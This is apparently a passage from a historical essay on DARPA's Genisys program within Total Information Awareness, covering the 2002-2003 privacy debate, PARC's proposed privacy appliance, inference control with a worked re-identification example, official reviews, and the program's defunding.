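1. The danger to privacy is a central store of dossiers on ordinary people.
2. Genisys would leave records in the databases that already held them and extract only the answers to specific queries.
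3. Genisys would therefore not create that danger.

In its May 2003 report to Congress, DARPA argued that leaving the data in place was, on balance, good for privacy, because misuse would be easier if the government had complete possession of the records. It accepted that this did not remove every concern.

### The argument over dossiers

The best-known attack was William Safire's column *You Are a Suspect*, published in the New York Times on November 14, 2002. Safire (2002) warned that every credit card purchase, prescription, e-mail and bank deposit would go into "a virtual, centralized grand database". He was writing about TIA as a whole and never named Genisys, but the phrase came from the part of DARPA's call for proposals that became Genisys. In the passage EPIC quotes, the phrase referred to existing databases treated as one. Safire also told readers they had only "the next few weeks"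 to prevent this, although Genisys did not yet have a tested design. But DARPA had also asked for very large new databases in the same call, so the fear of a central store had some basis.

Six days later the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a reply, *No Orwellian Scheme Behind DARPA's Total Information Awareness System* (Scardaville, 2002). It argued that files on everyone would only "build new haystacks" around the terrorists. It also defended TIA as a whole, with only one paragraph on Genisys, and its evidence against dossiers came from the manager of EELD, the link-discovery program. Scardaville did expect TIA to produce a fuller "portfolio" on each suspected terrorist. He wanted only the CIA, the FBI and the intelligence arm of the new Department of Homeland Security to have access, with stiff penalties for abuse and no use against tax evasion or other common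 crimes.

Other critics thought it made little difference where the records were kept. The ACLU called the distributed design "a distinction without a difference", and EFF (2003) asked whether the lack of a real central database mattered. Suppose an analyst enters a woman's name, and the software returns her prescriptions from a pharmacy, her flights from an airline and her calls from a phone company. The query has created a dossier that exposes her to that analyst as fully as a stored file would.

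DARPA acknowledged to Congress that scattered personal data has a "practical obscurity", which TIA's search tools could eliminate. Its list of privacy interests included access to many combined facts about a person separately from the storage of personal information. The National Academies similarly noted in 2008 that a single travel or credit card record may reveal little, but many such records over time can give an intrusive picture of someone's life.

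There were still good reasons to prefer a federation, which would leave the data in separate databases. A thief could not get everyone's records by copying a single store, each database would have a record of an analyst's searches, and a company that kept its own records could refuse a request. But a federation protects people mainly from theft and bulk copying, and much less from an analyst with permission to search.

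The data probably would not all have stayed in its original databases, either. Even in May 2003, DARPA expected Genisys to "maintain current and prior knowledge" so that analysts could compare different periods. TIA was to record every step of an analysis in a "corporate memory", where the answers to past queries could accumulate. DARPA was also interested in "self-reporting data", which would report where it was and who was reading it whenever someone opened it. This feature would be useful only if copies left the original databases.

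Teresa Lunt, who led the privacy research at PARC, also rejected the idea of a central store. In an Associated Press story summarized in KDnuggets' *Teresa Lunt "Privacy protection device" to limit government investigation* (2003), she described TIA as a front end to privately owned databases of consumer records. Her answer was reassuring about where data would be stored but not about which data TIA would search, since DARPA's director had denied two months earlier that TIA planned to use private companies' transaction data.

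DARPA's argument about accuracy was weaker, because linking records creates new errors. DARPA claimed that TIA raised no accuracy problems of its own, since it took data as it found it and people could in theory make the same inquiries by hand. But if software wrongly decides that Yusuf Karim and Youssef Kareem are the same man, the combined record is false even if both original records are correct. Inquiries by hand also take effort, and that effort had kept scattered records obscure.

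### Dyer's three methods

DARPA had discussed safeguards before the public controversy. At the August 2002 conference, Dyer proposed three ways to protect people who had no connection with terrorism:

- Partitioning would separate identities from transactions. Analysts could reconnect them only with evidence and legal authority. It would also limit each user to the data that his or her role required.
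- Filters would keep irrelevant information out of the repository. They could also enforce laws about what the government may record and about whom.
- Software agents would search the repository for connections and delete whatever proved unrelated to terrorism, including material that the filters had missed.

Dyer called these methods "probably inadequate" and asked for new ideas. Removing a name does not hide someone whose other details are unusual enough, such as the only passenger from a small town to fly to Karachi that week. Software has to examine records before it can delete the irrelevant ones, and a purchase that looks irrelevant may turn out to matter months later.

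Filtering and deletion also depended on the government holding the data. Once DARPA described Genisys mainly as links between existing databases, these methods would have applied to less data, because Genisys could not delete a bank's own records. They could still have applied to the results analysts kept.

### Genisys Privacy Protection

DARPA featured its separate privacy program prominently in the report to Congress. EFF was unimpressed and accused DARPA of paying "lip service" to privacy.

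The program developed partitioning into selective revelation, in which an analyst first sees results without identities and needs further permission to see more. In a 2002 study for DARPA, quoted by the National Academies, a security barrier would separate the analyst from the private data. The query would run behind the barrier, and only a "sanitized" description of the result would reach the analyst. An analyst might learn that four people in a city fit a suspicious pattern, then get approval to see their travel histories, and get their names only if the evidence grew stronger.

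Genisys was to use role-based access control, in which standard rules tied to analysts' jobs would determine which data they could see. These rules would have replaced manual approval, so they would have sped up access for permitted analysts as well as blocking others.

A tamper-proof audit log would permanently record who had used which data. Software would search the log for unusual behavior, including splitting a search into many obscure queries to hide its purpose. An audit can deter people who expect someone to read the log, but it cannot prevent the first misuse.

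PARC was to combine these functions in a privacy appliance, a tamper-resistant device between the analyst and the database. In InformationWeek's *Putting Controls On Fed's Automated Intelligence Gathering*, Lunt also described civilian uses, such as letting researchers study surgical records without learning who the patients were. DARPA promised to make public the details of how the appliance would work.

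DARPA expected the first privacy algorithms by September 2003 and a "trusted guard" for personal data a year later. It did not expect the software for automating audits and detecting violations until the summer of 2006, a year after the virtually centralized databases were due. It said, however, that agencies would have to resolve the privacy issues before they deployed anything.

### How harmless queries can expose someone

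Inference control was meant to stop analysts from combining permitted answers to learn something they were not permitted to know. InformationWeek reported that the appliance would make it harder to narrow a query to a handful of people. The obvious way to do this, requiring each query to match a minimum number of people, is easy to defeat.

In this invented example, an analyst wants to find out whether Daniel Reyes, a factory worker, has received money from abroad. The appliance gives counts but no names, and it withholds any count below five.

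1. The analyst asks how many workers at the factory received money from abroad last year. The answer is 7.
2. The analyst asks the same question but excludes the worker born on May 2, 1968, knowing that only Reyes has that birthday. The answer is 6.
3. Since 7 − 6 = 1, Reyes is in the group.

If the second answer had also been 7, the analyst would have learned that Reyes was not in the group. Both counts are above the minimum, and neither query contains a name.

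PARC planned to prevent this by tracking what each analyst had already learned. DARPA described software that would meter information from all sources and cut it off at a "knowledge threshold" unless the appropriate authority approved more. In the example, the appliance would answer the first query and record it. When the second query arrived, the appliance would calculate that the two groups of workers differed by only one person, withhold the count and log the attempt.

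The appliance would have to withhold the second count whether it was 6 or 7. If it withheld the count only when the two differed, the analyst could infer from the refusal that Reyes had received money. It would also have to compare queries from different analysts, because two colleagues could each ask one of the questions. And it could not track what an analyst already knew from a newspaper or a conversation. DARPA called the problem difficult because people can combine known information with other information in "an infinite number of ways".

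The National Academies found few details of how PARC would solve the privacy problem. PARC's researchers had mentioned k-anonymity, which the Academies described as combining records into groups of size k and reporting a sum or average for each group. If k is 5, an analyst would see the average payment to five people but no individual payments. The Academies noted that PARC had not explained what analysts could do with such data, and that neither this method nor any other confidentiality tool helps once an authorized user receives fully linked records.

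Combining databases can identify people who are anonymous in each one. Suppose a pharmacy describes a customer only as one of five women of a certain age in a town, and an airline describes a passenger only as one of six employees of a certain company. If software links the two records and only one woman belongs to both groups, the combined record identifies her. The National Academies concluded that "safe releases" from separate databases do not guarantee privacy after a merger, which is a serious problem for Genisys because its purpose was to query databases together.

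PARC knew about this problem, and its design had a privacy appliance for each database and another for the combined data. But the software behind the appliances would still have needed identifiable records to match people across databases. The National Academies thought this implied some form of multiparty computation, a family of encryption methods that lets several organizations calculate a joint result without sharing their data. In 2008 they still listed how to combine these methods with inference control among the real questions about the design.

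### Fishing expeditions and control of the appliance

Cameron Sturdevant, an analyst at a technology magazine, attacked Genisys by name in eWeek's *Privacy Appliance is Anything But* (2003). He thought the privacy appliance would enable "fishing expeditions" because searches would start from invented scenarios rather than specific legal cases. He also warned businesses that the project would damage their customers' trust. In eWeek's *Pull the Plug on Privacy Appliances* (2003), he added that most of the records searched would concern lawful business and that companies would bear the burden of the searches.

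Mark Bernstein, president of PARC, replied in *Privacy Appliance Is OK* (2003) that the owners of the data would own and run the privacy appliances and decide what access to give the government. Even if a company granted broad access, its appliance would block inappropriate disclosures. Analysts would need the equivalent of a search warrant to see identities. A "trusted, independent organization" would run an additional appliance for queries across several sources.

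The proposal for owner control was more specific than DARPA's plan, which left control to "some appropriate oversight authority". Privacy advocates had objected to that vagueness, according to Route Fifty's *Cyber Eye* (2003). Owner control would have let a company refuse a search, but its customers would have had no say if it agreed. Government agencies would have been the owners of government databases, so owner control alone would not have provided an outside check on searches of them.

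Bernstein's reply also left much of the fishing-expedition objection unanswered. The appliance would hide the names of the people whose records it searched, but the software would still search the records of people whom nobody suspected. Whether that invades privacy depends on when the harm begins. Sturdevant objected to the scanning itself, while PARC designed the appliance on the assumption that the harm begins when a person can connect a record to someone.

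### Court orders before a crime

Route Fifty quoted David Sobel, EPIC's general counsel, as calling court-ordered surveillance for crimes not yet committed "completely alien to our judicial system". He was criticizing TIA's wider method of searching for future attackers, but his objection applied directly to the appliance because analysts would presumably use a court order to get past its restrictions.

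The objection, as Route Fifty reported it, was too broad. Planning an attack with others can already be a crime, and US law has long let a special court authorize surveillance of suspected foreign agents before any attack. But that court's judges consider evidence about a particular target. PARC's promise of something like a search warrant did not settle how much evidence a pattern match would provide. If fewer than 1 in 100 people on a list are terrorists, as in the earlier calculation, being on the list is weak grounds for revealing someone's name. An investigator would need other evidence, but might not be able to find it while the appliance hid the name.

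### The official reviews

The Department of Defense Inspector General reviewed TIA as a whole and reported in 2003, after Congress had cut off funding. The auditors thought the technology could prove valuable against terrorism but said DARPA could have done more to minimize the risk of government abuse. Without earlier attention to privacy, the Pentagon risked paying for systems it could not deploy or would have to rebuild. The auditors recommended a privacy impact assessment before similar research continued, and an ombudsman to examine each technology.

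The Pentagon's director of research and engineering accepted both recommendations but wanted the assessments to focus on specific uses and to come before tools went into operation. DARPA's director objected that no rule required an assessment. The auditors agreed there was no firm requirement but considered an assessment prudent. They did not conclude that DARPA had violated anyone's privacy.

The Secretary of Defense had also set up a group of outside experts, the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee. In June 2003, the ACLU's Jay Stanley told the committee that much of the confusion about TIA came from officials' "constantly changing explanations" (Stanley (2003), in *Statement of Jay Stanley on Terrorist Information Awareness*). In 2004 the committee recommended a framework for government data mining in general. A legal review, *Beyond the War on Terrorism* (2005), called the recommendations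 a generally solid baseline for protecting privacy but asked for more work on the quality of government data and the role of judges, which DARPA and PARC had also left unsettled.

### The end of the privacy research

Congress's ban on TIA funding also stopped the program's work on protecting privacy. The National Academies found it ironic that various agencies continued to research and use data mining while the research on privacy technology ended. They quote K. A. Taipale, a scholar of law and technology, who thought the defunding was likely to be a "pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties because similar projects would continue where Congress and the public could not easily review them. Taipale was defending TIA as a public research project, but the privacy features he feared losing were the ones Genisys Privacy Protection worked on. Lunt, whose project was one of two privacy efforts that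 lost funding, called the government's decisions "very inconsistent", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Data mining continues amid privacy concerns*.

PARC's final report has a later date, however. In *Protecting the Privacy of Individuals in Terrorist Tracking Applications*, Golle, Thornton and colleagues (2005) proposed inference control, access control and permanent audit logs, the main elements of the earlier plans. InternetNews gave the PARC contract an almost identical title in 2003, so this was almost certainly the same project.

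The research may have ended before 2005, since contractors often write up their results after the work is over. PARC's 42-month contract would have run until about October 2006 if PARC had completed it. The abstract describes a "proposed solution" and mentions no working device. In 2008 the National Academies knew of no publicly available prototypes from after the cutoff.

PARC most likely lost its funding in late 2003 and published the design later, though some money may have continued. Major General Paul Nielsen of the Air Force, whose research laboratory had awarded PARC's contract, told the advisory committee in November 2003 that the classified annex to the spending law might affect Genisys, but his remark does not establish that the annex paid for any privacy research.
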